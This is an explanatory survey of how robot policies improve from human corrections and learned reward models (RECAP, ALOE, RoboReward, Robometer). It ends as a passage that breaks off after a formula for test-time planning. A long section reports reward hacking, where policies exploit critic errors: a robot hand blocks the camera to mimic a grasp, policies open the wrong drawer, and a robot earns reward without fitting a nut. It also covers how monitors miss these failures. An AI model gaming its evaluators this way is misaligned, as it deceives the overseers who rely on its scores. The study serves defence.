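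Across seven real tasks on two robots, average success rose from 40.0% to 81.0%. People supplied no corrective actions during the two rounds, but they still had to reset the scene and label the outcome of all 40 attempts on each task. Chen and colleagues report the number of attempts but not the hours of human work.

Their experiments separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of more data. On the five tasks for one of the robots, they trained several policies on the same recorded attempts and changed only what they did with the failed states. Each policy had 75 trials:

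| Training target for failed states | Success |
|---|---|
| No correction | 62.7% |
| Action copied from a similar successful state | 58.7% |
| Candidate with the lowest predicted value | 48.0% |
| Random candidate | 52.0% |
| Candidate with the median predicted value | 57.3% |
| Candidate chosen by a general-purpose vision-language model | 64.0% |
| Candidate with the highest predicted value | 85.3% |

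The policy succeeded 41.3% of the time on these tasks before the extra attempts. More experience without corrections raised this by about 21 points, and the corrections added about 23 more. The gain from corrections is too large to attribute to chance and is the clearest evidence among these studies that corrections help beyond adding data.

The table also suggests that poor corrections can be worse than none. Random candidates came from the same generator as the best ones, but the policy trained on them scored about 11 points lower than the policy with no corrections. The benefit therefore depends on the models that rank the candidates.

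Chen and colleagues tested the ranking directly by returning a real robot to 30 failed states. From each state, the robot carried out one proposed chunk before the original policy took over again. The highest-ranked proposal led to success in 19 cases, the median one in 10 and the lowest in 1, so the ranking was informative. Some of the 11 top-ranked proposals that failed may have moved the robot in the right direction but not far enough, since each repair covers only one chunk of 30 steps.

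The method works best on small errors. The researchers examined 37 failed attempts. Fourteen departed only slightly from a successful path, and all 14 supplied repairs for training. Only 10 of the 15 larger but recoverable failures did so, because the system often found no similar successful state. For example, it can easily match a gripper that is a centimetre too high with a past success, but it may find no match for a bowl lying on its side.

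In the other eight attempts, the scene had changed so much that the robot could no longer complete the task. The checks on similarity and progress rejected 77% of the proposed repairs for these attempts, but 18% passed every check and went into the training data. These repairs made up about 7% of all the corrections the policy learned from.

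## Learning from scores of the robot's own attempts

Unlike a correction, a score rates a policy's action without showing what the policy should have done instead. But scores are much easier to collect, because nobody has to work out a better movement for each mistake. They can also reward speed, so a policy that learns from them can become faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, uses such scores in a method called RECAP. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) tests RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes.

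### The reward and the value function

In RECAP, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the rewards follow from that label:

- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt
- −C for the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large penalty
- −1 for every other step

The total is highest when the robot completes the task in as few steps as possible.

A value function then uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how much reward is still to come. If an attempt is certain to succeed, the value is minus the number of steps left, so −40 means the robot has about 40 steps to go. A risk of failure lowers the value. For example, if the robot needs about 30 more steps and has a 10% chance of a penalty of 100, the value is also about −40.

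The value function is a vision-language model, smaller than the one in the policy. It learns from recorded attempts to predict, at each moment, the total reward that followed. Amin and colleagues rescale the values for each task to between −1 and 0 to make long and short tasks comparable, but raw step counts are easier to follow. They show examples of the value dropping when the robot makes a mistake, though they don't report how often a mistake leads to a drop.

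### Calculating the advantage

The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the value function expected. Over N steps, it is

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t),

where r is the reward at each step and V(o_t) is the value of what the robot observes at step t.

Suppose the robot is reaching for the bowl, the value is −40, and N is 10. The ten steps cost 10 points. If the robot gets a firm grip and the value rises to −20, the advantage is

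−10 + (−20) − (−40) = +10.

The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10 steps. If the bowl slips instead and the value falls to −45, the advantage is

−10 + (−45) − (−40) = −15.

The robot has used 10 steps and is now 5 steps further from finishing. If the value had risen to −30, the advantage would be zero, because the robot would have made exactly the expected progress.

When RECAP trains on a robot's attempts at a particular task, N is 50, which is one second of movement. Some mistakes take longer than that to show. If a poor grip on the rim causes a drop three seconds later, the grip gets a low score only if the value function already rates it as poor. Otherwise, the harmless carrying movement just before the drop gets the low score.

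### Telling the policy which actions were good

RECAP converts the advantage into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and adds it to the policy's input during training. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, and to associate each with its label. When the robot is working, the system always supplies the positive label.

By Bayes' rule, the policy then chooses an action a with probability

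π(a | o, positive) = π(a | o) · P(positive | o, a) / P(positive | o).

Suppose the robot gripped the bowl by the rim in 70 attempts and by the side in 30, and 20% of the rim grips and 80% of the side grips received a positive label. There are then 14 positive rim grips and 24 positive side grips. Given the positive label, the policy should choose the side 24 times in 38, or 63% of the time, compared with 30% before.

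RECAP leaves out the label in 30% of training examples, so the policy also learns how to act without one. The system can then exaggerate the label's effect. Squaring that effect in this example would raise the share of side grips to 87%. Amin and colleagues exaggerate it only moderately, because too much exaggeration makes the robot's movements overly aggressive.

The label can only favour actions that are already in the data. If the robot had never tried a side grip, a positive label would not produce one. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP depends on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find new solutions.

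For most tasks, the researchers set the threshold for a positive label so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive, rather than setting it at zero. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%, so only the fastest progress qualified. An action can therefore turn out better than expected and still get a negative label.

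### Human corrections

When a person takes over during an attempt, RECAP labels every action in the correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. The robot's own actions from the same attempt can also stay in the training data, with labels based on the value function's predictions, whereas RaC discards them. If the robot reaches for a bowl well but then grips it badly and drops it, RECAP can use the reach as a good example and the grip as a bad one.

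Labelling all corrections as positive assumes that the person always acts well. Amin and colleagues admit that even experts can't guarantee this, partly because taking over disrupts the task. Corrections also do little to make the policy faster. On the T-shirt task, the policy became so fast that people had trouble improving on it, and the researchers used no corrections.

After each round, the policy and the value function train on all the data collected for the task so far. They start from the original pretrained models each time, which helps prevent errors from building up over several rounds.

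### Results by task

Amin and colleagues measured success within a time limit and throughput, the number of successes per hour. They compared the final policy with one trained on demonstrations of the same task, before it had practised:

| Task | Attempts collected | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 unaided in each of two rounds | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
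| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success still below 90% |
| Double espresso | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections, in one round | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
| Box assembly | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput fell after one round, then doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling the box |

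The espresso robot also ran for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

In a further test, the researchers tried to stop the robot from making one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without human intervention, but its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so people may have contributed to the result.

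These gains come from both the scores and the additional data. To test the scoring method, the researchers trained policies with two other methods on the same T-shirt attempts. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies actions with a high advantage more strongly and largely ignores the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly towards higher advantages while limiting the size of each change. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP. The researchers didn't test the simplest alternative, which is to copy only the successful attempts.

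### What Physical Intelligence has done since

RECAP retrains a large model on hundreds of attempts. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a faster method, which freezes the VLA after a short preparation and trains two small networks on the robot itself. One network adjusts the VLA's actions and the other scores them. Both take a compressed summary of the VLA's internal features as input and are small enough to update hundreds of times a second.

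With this method, the robot practises only the most delicate part of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. For plugging in an Ethernet cable, it needed 15 minutes of robot data, or two hours including resets and other delays. The median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original policy and 146 for a person steering the robot.

RECAP also produced a separate specialist for each task. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a single general model can match the specialists' success rates and sometimes exceed their throughput. The model was trained partly on the attempts collected during RECAP training. Each attempt came with a description of its quality and speed, so the model could learn from poor attempts without imitating them by default. These descriptions cover a wider range than RECAP's positive and negative labels.

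In October 2026, the company announced a trial service that lets outside developers upload data from their own robots, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them remotely (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

### Credit for an empty grasp

RECAP's value function scores situations rather than actions, and it learns from a mixture of demonstrations, old policies and human corrections. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALOE* that it therefore estimates how well this mixture would do, which can differ from how well the current policy would do. In one of their examples, critics of this kind gave a high advantage to moments when the gripper had closed on nothing.

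Human rescues are a likely cause. Suppose the value is −40 before the robot reaches for the bowl, and ten steps later its gripper is closed but empty. In most recordings of this situation, a person took over and finished the task in 20 steps, so the value function has learned to predict −20. The empty grasp then gets an advantage of +10, the same as the firm grip. If the robot would need 60 steps to finish the task without help, the value should be −60 and the advantage −30.

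ALOE's critic scores a situation together with a chunk of actions, written Q(s, a). Its training target for a chunk of h actions is

y = Σ γᵏ r_{t+k} + γʰ · E[Q(s_{t+h}, a′)].

The sum covers the rewards received during the chunk. The discount γ, set at 0.99, gives slightly less weight to later rewards. The last term is the predicted score of a′, which is what the current policy would do next. After an empty grasp, the target therefore depends on how the robot would continue rather than on how a person once did.

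The advantage of a recorded chunk is its score minus the average score of the chunks that the current policy would choose in the same situation. Chunks with a higher advantage count more in training. Because a critic can greatly overestimate the scores of actions that are rare in its training data, ALOE trains two critics and uses the lower score.

Yang and colleagues compared four methods on π0.5, with 60 trials for each result:

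| Task | Copying successes only | AWR | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 43% | 65% | – | 80% |
| Folding laundry | 43% | 52% | – | 59% |
| Sorting products | 82% | 80% | – | 87% |
| Placing phone accessories | 55% | 80% | 70% | 95% |

The first column provides a comparison that the RECAP study lacked. RECAP beat copying successes by 15 points on the accessories task, but AWR's scores gave no benefit on product sorting. ALOE performed best on every task, and its lead was largest on the tasks that required the most precision.

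RECAP's 70% is harder to interpret. RECAP scored below AWR here but above it in Amin and colleagues' tests. The ALOE team ran its own version of RECAP on an older model, without the original's scored pretraining, and labeled only the top 10% of the robot's actions positive. The original labeled about 40% positive for most tasks, so a better-tuned version might have done better.

The evidence on the critics themselves is also mixed. On new attempts by the current policy, the linear correlation between predicted scores and actual results was 0.96 for ALOE and 0.76 for the type of critic used in AWR and RECAP. The rank correlations were almost the same, at 0.93 and 0.91. ALOE's main strength was therefore judging how much better one moment was than another. This matters for training because the size of an action's advantage determines how strongly the policy copies it.

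In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring actions the robot hasn't tried carries its own risk. If the critic overrates such an action, the error enters the training target for the previous step and can spread from there. Their method, RAPolicy, scores only recorded actions. With one to two hours of practice, it averaged 86% across four tasks, while ALOE averaged 35%.

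That test used only 20 trials per task and started from ten demonstrations, whereas ALOE's original experiments started from 50 to 150 and then collected at least 50 successes in each of several rounds. The test is therefore better evidence that ALOE learns slowly than that it ends up performing worse. Each of these three studies found its own method best, and no independent group has yet compared the three methods.

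### Scoring any task from video

All these methods need someone to judge whether each attempt succeeded. A general reward model could do this from video for any task, which would remove one of the main reasons to keep a person beside the robot.

To build such a model in *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first tested what kind of score works best. In simulation, policies learned faster from a model that rated progress than from one that only predicted success or failure. A five-point scale worked about as well as a continuous one, so they had the model score each attempt at its end from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task completed).

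Public robot data contains few failures, so Lee and colleagues created lower-scoring examples from videos of successes. They changed the instructions paired with videos, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. A vision-language model then rejected examples whose scores didn't fit. Adding real successes and failures from RoboArena, scored by people, brought the total to 45,072 training examples.

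The larger RoboReward model was off by an average of 0.67 points on the five-point scale across 2,831 test examples that people had checked, compared with 0.89 before this training and 0.69 for GPT-5 mini. Its error varied between robots and was 1.39 points on one two-armed robot.

The artificial examples reduced the average error of a smaller version of the model from 1.45 points to 0.85. But they made no improvement on RoboArena's real failures (0.81 with them and 0.80 without). A shortened or relabelled video still shows a robot moving competently, so a model can't learn from it what a slipping bowl looks like. This may help explain why the same model did worse than its starting point in FailBench, where most of the failures happened naturally.

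Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot on two tasks, with 20 trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's scores were clearly good enough to learn from, although a person's were better. The gap was small, at five successes on the first task and two on the second, so chance could explain some of it.

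A single score at the end of a long attempt doesn't identify which part went wrong. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score progress at every frame. For a successful demonstration of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so halfway through the video counts as half the task. This measure is crude if the robot spends most of its time on one difficult step, and it doesn't work for failures, where progress can rise and then fall.

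For failed attempts, Liang and colleagues instead train the model to decide which of two videos better carries out an instruction. They make these pairs without asking people to compare them:

- a success and a failure at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction
- a normal video and one that runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its progress

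The two videos in each pair have the same number of frames, because the model might otherwise learn to judge attempts by their length. The training data contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

In tests that included six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions, Robometer's scores ranked progress more accurately than earlier models' scores, with a correlation 14% higher on average. Robometer was also 32% better, in relative terms, at distinguishing successes from poorer attempts. Policies trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. These ratios don't show whether the policies were reliable, because the alternative may rarely have succeeded.

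### Turning an explanation into a reward

A critic's explanation of a failure can also become a score. In Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Based Task Adaptation for Self-Improving VLA*, a system called Reflective Self-Adaptation does this in four stages:

1. A vision-language model watches videos of recent failures, identifies the main cause and proposes a remedy in words.
2. It picks components that match the remedy from a library of ready-made reward functions, such as approaching an object, avoiding one or keeping two parts aligned.
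3. It decides how the components should combine. AND adds their scores together, OR takes the highest, and IF makes one count only when another condition holds.
4. It sets the weights and thresholds, using the recorded positions and speeds of objects during the failures.

The result is a dense reward, which gives feedback at every step, not only at the end. The system adds it to the ordinary reward for success and trains the policy with PPO. Every five rounds, it examines the latest failures and revises the reward.

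For the bowl, the model might conclude that the robot moved on before it had a proper grip. It could then reward movement towards the drawer only if the gripper is holding the bowl:

R = R_grip + G · R_drawer,

where G is close to 1 when the bowl is in the gripper and close to 0 when it isn't. Without G, the robot would earn R_drawer by carrying nothing to the drawer. The library limits what the model can get wrong, since it chooses and adjusts tested functions instead of writing its own. But these functions need to know where objects are, which a simulator can report exactly and a real robot has to estimate.

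A reward that looks sensible can still be wrong. If G responds to closed fingers and not to the bowl, the robot can collect the reward by closing an empty gripper. Li and colleagues call this risk reward hacking, and it is the main reason they added a second path that imitates only successful attempts. A failed attempt never becomes an example to copy, however high its dense reward.

The second path also helps when the policy is too weak to learn from practice. If the success rate is very low, the vision-language model sets an easier version of the task, and the robot's successes at it become its first good examples. Li and colleagues report that the whole system learned faster and reached higher success rates than the methods they compared it with.

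However, the two paths aren't fully independent, because the system uses the dense reward, among other inputs, to rank successful attempts by quality before imitating them. A faulty reward can therefore influence which successes the policy copies most, though it can't make the system imitate a failed attempt.

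## When the policy learns to please its critic

Li and colleagues added their imitation path because they expected the policy to exploit mistakes in its reward. Any critic whose scores are used for training carries this risk, even one that judges ordinary attempts well. Developers usually test a critic on recorded attempts by people, or by policies that never trained against it. If the critic overrates one kind of failure, training can push the policy towards that failure and make it common, even if it was rare in the test.

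People can be fooled in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people watched a screen and judged whether a robot hand was holding an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Errors a policy can exploit

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score language models during training. They conclude that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The model couldn't influence which rewards were wrong, so it couldn't learn to exploit the errors.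 In another study, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

If a robot critic mistakes a closed gripper for a successful grasp, the policy can exploit the error, since any policy can learn to close its gripper. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that the damage from a critic's errors depends on how the critic is used. The errors tend to average out when the critic ranks finished attempts. But when the critic supplies the reward, training pushes the policy toward attempts the critic overrates, and one type of overrated attempt can be enough to make the score useless.

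Some evidence supports testing critics on recorded attempts. Lee and colleagues found that, on three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the policy trained with it. But a policy's success rate doesn't measure what the robot does when it fails.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined those failures. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm.

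The policy first learned from demonstrations, then practised with PPO for 5,040 attempts. Its reward came from Robometer, a general reward model by Liang and colleagues, which used eight camera images to estimate how likely the attempt was to have succeeded. The simulator separately recorded which drawers had moved, so the researchers could measure outcomes without relying on Robometer.

Over five training runs with the reward model, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. When the same policy trained on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures barely changed. The increase in wrong-object failures therefore came from the reward model, not from training in general.

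Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoboReward-8B, the larger model by Lee and colleagues, and got much the same result. They also ran some of the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each entry:

| Source of the reward | Success, simulated | Wrong object, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong object, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
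| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with the repair described below | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the real arm, Robometer's policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the simulator's measure. The 95% interval is about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

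A developer could easily miss this, because the success rate went up and Robometer appeared accurate, with a ROC-AUC of 85.0% for telling the original policy's successes from its failures. But in 352 of the 424 failures, neither drawer opened far enough to count, and these failures are easy to recognise. The ROC-AUC for telling successes from wrong-object failures was only 53.9%, close to guessing.

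Robometer's scores seem to depend on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction names. The scores fell almost to zero when the researchers changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", but when they changed it to name the upper drawer, attempts that had opened the middle one still scored higher.

### Predicting the effect before training

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, so that a smaller β allows the policy to change more. The best policy then gives each possible attempt τ the probability

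π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀ is the original policy and r is the critic's score. High-scoring attempts become more common at the expense of low-scoring ones.

Here is an example with invented scores and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Score | Share before | exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 0.9 | 30% | 6.05 | 58% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.7 | 10% | 4.06 | 13% |
| Nothing moved | 0.2 | 60% | 1.49 | 29% |

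The last column is each starting share multiplied by its weight and divided by the total, 3.12. The critic ranks the outcomes correctly, yet the wrong drawer becomes more common because most of the attempts it replaces scored only 0.2. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, 0.46 here.

Now suppose the critic gives the wrong drawer 0.9 and the correct one 0.7. At β = 0.5, success still rises, from 30% to 45%, while the wrong drawer goes from 10% to 22%. At β = 0.1, success falls back to 29% and the wrong drawer reaches 71%. So a success rate that rises early in training may fall with more training.

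Something similar happened when the researchers limited training to choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the policy's movements. Over two runs with one training algorithm, successes fell from 22 to 8 out of 128 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107.

The formula needs only the original policy's attempts, so developers can also use it as a check before training. They run the policy, label each outcome, score the attempts with the critic and compare the averages. On the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the formula correctly predicts an increase in those failures.

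The second task was to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The original policy chose a cube mainly by its position and usually stacked the decoy instead of the target, not in addition to it, so the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would make wrong stacks more common in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

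The check gave the right answer in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. But the nine studies cover only two tasks, and the developer has to know which outcomes compete. In one harmless stacking arrangement, wrong stacks scored about 0.52 while all attempts averaged 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawer would have given a false alarm.

The check also covers only failures that someone has anticipated and labeled and that the original policy already produces, so it misses tricks the policy first learns during training.

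### Removing the reward for the wrong object

The repair changes the images that Robometer scores, and nobody has to label any attempts. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, redraws the eight images and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, that drawer now appears closed, so the robot gets little credit for moving it.

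This lowered the average score for wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. As the table above shows, training then raised success about as much as training with the simulator's measure did, with almost no increase in wrong-object failures. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared.

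Redrawing the images without moving the objects back didn't help. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved reduced successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts, because 85 of the original policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore each object's position, so it can't be used to score practice on a real robot. It may also hide damage. If the robot knocks over a glass while reaching for the bowl, the program stands the glass up again before the critic judges the attempt. The repair could also interfere with tasks that require moving an unnamed obstacle, since the redrawn images would show the obstacle back in its original place.

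### The nut that was never assembled

The policy in CRITICHACK did get better at its task, but *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes one that didn't. A simulated robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, and a general-purpose vision-language model judged from video whether it had succeeded. As training went on, the robot earned more reward but never fitted the nut onto the peg. The model often labelled attempts successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

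Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a few demonstrations to improve the critic's instructions before training starts. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive moments, and a person marks when the task is complete. A second vision-language model examines the critic's mistakes on these clips and rewrites the task description. The system keeps the new wording if it improves

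true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate.

The small weight on true positives means that avoiding false rewards takes priority over recognising every success. On a can-moving task, the share of unfinished clips that the critic accepted fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of completed clips it recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same three demonstrations that the system used to choose the wording, so the critic would probably make more mistakes on new attempts.

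The policies did improve, however. Success rose by up to 40% on simulated tasks compared with the original instruction. On a real arm learning to put a lid on a pot, success was 20% higher after about 100 attempts and about the same as with a hand-written success test. That experiment had three training runs for each kind of reward.

Some of the new instructions were odd. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because that wording suited how the critic interpreted the images. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that instructions fitted to a few demonstrations may work less well if the camera view or lighting changes.

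Demonstrations can teach a critic to distinguish lifting a nut from fitting it, but a demonstration of opening the middle drawer contains no example of opening the upper one. *RARM* (2026) uses a single demonstration more directly, rewarding the robot only for high-confidence progress along the demonstrated path. This reduced false rewards, but it requires a demonstration that represents the task well.

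### Blind spots shared by policy and critic

A robot's policy and critic may also make the same mistakes if they come from the same model or learned from the same recordings. Suppose that whenever the gripper is above the drawer in the demonstrations, it is holding the bowl. The policy may learn to open the gripper there whether or not it is holding the bowl, and the critic may learn to treat that movement as success.

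How many failures go undetected depends on how much the critic's errors overlap with the policy's. Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 100 attempts and a critic misses 10% of failures in general. The critic would miss two of this policy's failures if they are typical, but 12 if it misses 60% of them. Its published accuracy would be the same in both cases.

Few studies have measured this in robots. Wan and colleagues note that a score from the robot's own model can be high when the model doesn't detect a failure, but they don't estimate how often this happens. They describe research on how far a policy can exploit a learned robot critic as "largely undeveloped". Their search ended in July 2026. CRITICHACK fills part of that gap, though it used separate models for its policies and critics.

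The closest test is in AgentRoboCritic, where GPT-6 Astra judged its own actions more strictly than other models judged them. This is some evidence against a large shared blind spot. But the policy wasn't training against those judgements, and the test didn't include failures by a different policy. A better experiment would have two models each control a robot and then judge both sets of failures. If each model missed more of its own failures than the other model did, that would suggest a shared blind spot.

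A different critic may not catch the first one's errors. Robometer and RoboReward are separate models, but both rewarded opening the wrong drawer, so a developer who used one to check the other would have found little wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for language models, in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

They also describe an experiment in which a language model supplied its own reward by counting its most common answer to a question as correct. The accuracy of this reward fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. These numbers may not apply to robots, which learn from different data and feedback, but a rising score would be equally poor evidence of a robot's progress.

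### Independent sensors

A sensor that the critic doesn't normally use can reveal errors that its cameras miss. In an example from *TACTIC* (2026), a robot tightening a nut has to detect by touch when the nut is tight, because the images don't show this clearly. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot that missed a tube tried again when it had touch sensing but not when it relied on cameras alone. On the other tasks, it retried after a missed grasp either way.

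Touch can also be ambiguous. *CoTacWAM* (2026) notes that a plug meets strong resistance both when it slides into place and when it hits the panel beside the socket. Its detector therefore uses the recent history of force and movement, and confirms a failure only if the signal lasts. The researchers train the detector separately from the policy, which removes one source of shared errors.

These results concern detecting failures and don't show how well touch sensing would hold up as a reward. A robot might learn to press its fingers against the counter to imitate the feel of a bowl. Touch also wouldn't solve the problem in CRITICHACK, because the wrong drawer handle probably feels much like the right one.

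An unreliable extra check can increase reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. Adding a keyword-based reward for mentioning visual details raised the rate of reward hacking from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. In a separate test on charts, using a vision-language model to check whether the details matched the image reduced hacking.

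### Checks held out from training

Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with both its own critic and a panel of critics it never trained against. They then compare the two gains:

gain according to the panel / gain according to the training critic.

If the training critic's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and the panel's rises from 0.38 to 0.47, the ratio of the gains is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3, so only about a third of the improvement appears in the panel's scores. A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if the panel doesn't miss the same errors as the training critic.

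People can provide a more independent check, but they need to record what happened in each failure as well as count the successes. They also need fairly large samples. In CRITICHACK, wrong-object failures rose from 14% to 25% of attempts. A person who watched 100 attempts before training and 100 afterwards could only just distinguish that rise from chance.

Occasional checks are better at revealing reward hacking than at preventing it. In one language-model study that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a trusted checker at every tenth training step was enough when an exploitable error had only stalled learning. To prevent complete collapse, the researchers had to use the checker at every second step, and the model still produced the behaviour that triggered the error. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully,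 but not when they chose them at random. A robot's supervisor may therefore need a random sample to estimate how often the critic is wrong and a targeted sample to correct it.

### Refreshing the critic

A critic can also learn from the attempts that exploit it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes VICE, a robot-learning method that keeps retraining its success classifier, using states the current policy reaches as examples of failure. This makes it harder for the policy to keep exploiting the same mistake, but once the policy starts to succeed, the classifier may also learn to reject real successes.

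The critic may need frequent updates. *CoRe* (2026), which studies video generation, reports that a model can learn to exploit a fixed critic within a few hundred training updates, so its method continually retrains the critic on the model's latest output. A retrained critic can still have new weaknesses. In a language-model study that Gupta and Joshi cite, retraining a judge on known tricks prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without retraining, but a new search found tricks that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

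For robots, the best evidence comes from another experiment by Luo and colleagues, who trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts with correct labels from the simulator. Of these, 288 came from policies at earlier stages of the project, including some that had trained against a learned reward. When a policy practised with this classifier as its reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures didn't increase. When the same starting policy practised with Robometer as its reward, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8. The classifier had the advantage of correct labels for this exact task, so the experiment doesn't show how much the attempts by trained policies contributed.

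Each policy update can also make a monitor's threshold out of date. Wan and colleagues point out that once a policy has trained against its monitor, new attempts may no longer resemble those used for conformal calibration. The team then needs to collect and label attempts by the updated policy before relying on the stated false-alarm rate again.

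## Learning from reflection after deployment

After a robot starts working in someone's kitchen, its developers can still collect its attempts, retrain its policy and install the new version. The Munich robot that stops when it is unsure learns this way, with a person showing it what to do. A robot that could learn lasting lessons from its own reflections wouldn't have to wait for a new version. If it found that a large pot fits only in the bottom drawer, it could stop filling that drawer with bowls the same afternoon.

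A robot could store the lesson in its model's parameters or in a written note that the model reads before it acts. Test-time training changes the parameters by updating the model during deployment, using the experience it is gathering. The new parameters affect the robot's behaviour without the model having to read a note, but nobody can read them to see what the robot has learned, and the change may also affect unrelated tasks. A person can read, correct or delete a note, but the note helps only if the model follows it.

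### Changing the parameters during a task

Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, developed Reflective Test-Time Planning, which updates a model while it is still working on a task. The model plans in words, with actions such as "put the bowl in the drawer", and a separate controller moves the arm. Three copies of the same model do different jobs: an action model proposes actions, an inner critic judges them beforehand, and an outer critic judges them afterwards. The system works as follows:

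1. The action model proposes several different actions.
2. The inner critic writes a short assessment of each proposal and scores it from 0 to 100.
3. The robot carries out the proposal with the highest score.
4. The outer critic compares the scene before and after, explains what happened and gives its own score. The action model reads this critique before its next choice.
5. When the robot leaves a room, fails repeatedly or fills up its short-term record, the outer critic scores its earlier actions again, using what has happened since.
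6. The inner critic trains to predict these hindsight assessments, and the action model trains to favour actions with high hindsight scores. The outer critic stays the same.

The fifth step exists because an action that succeeds can later turn out to be a mistake. Suppose the robot puts a bowl in the bottom drawer. The bowl fits, so the outer critic gives the action 80 out of 100. Ten minutes later, the robot finds that the pot fits only in that drawer, and the critic lowers the score to 20.

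The system converts a hindsight score s into a reward between −1 and 1:

r = 2s/100 − 1.

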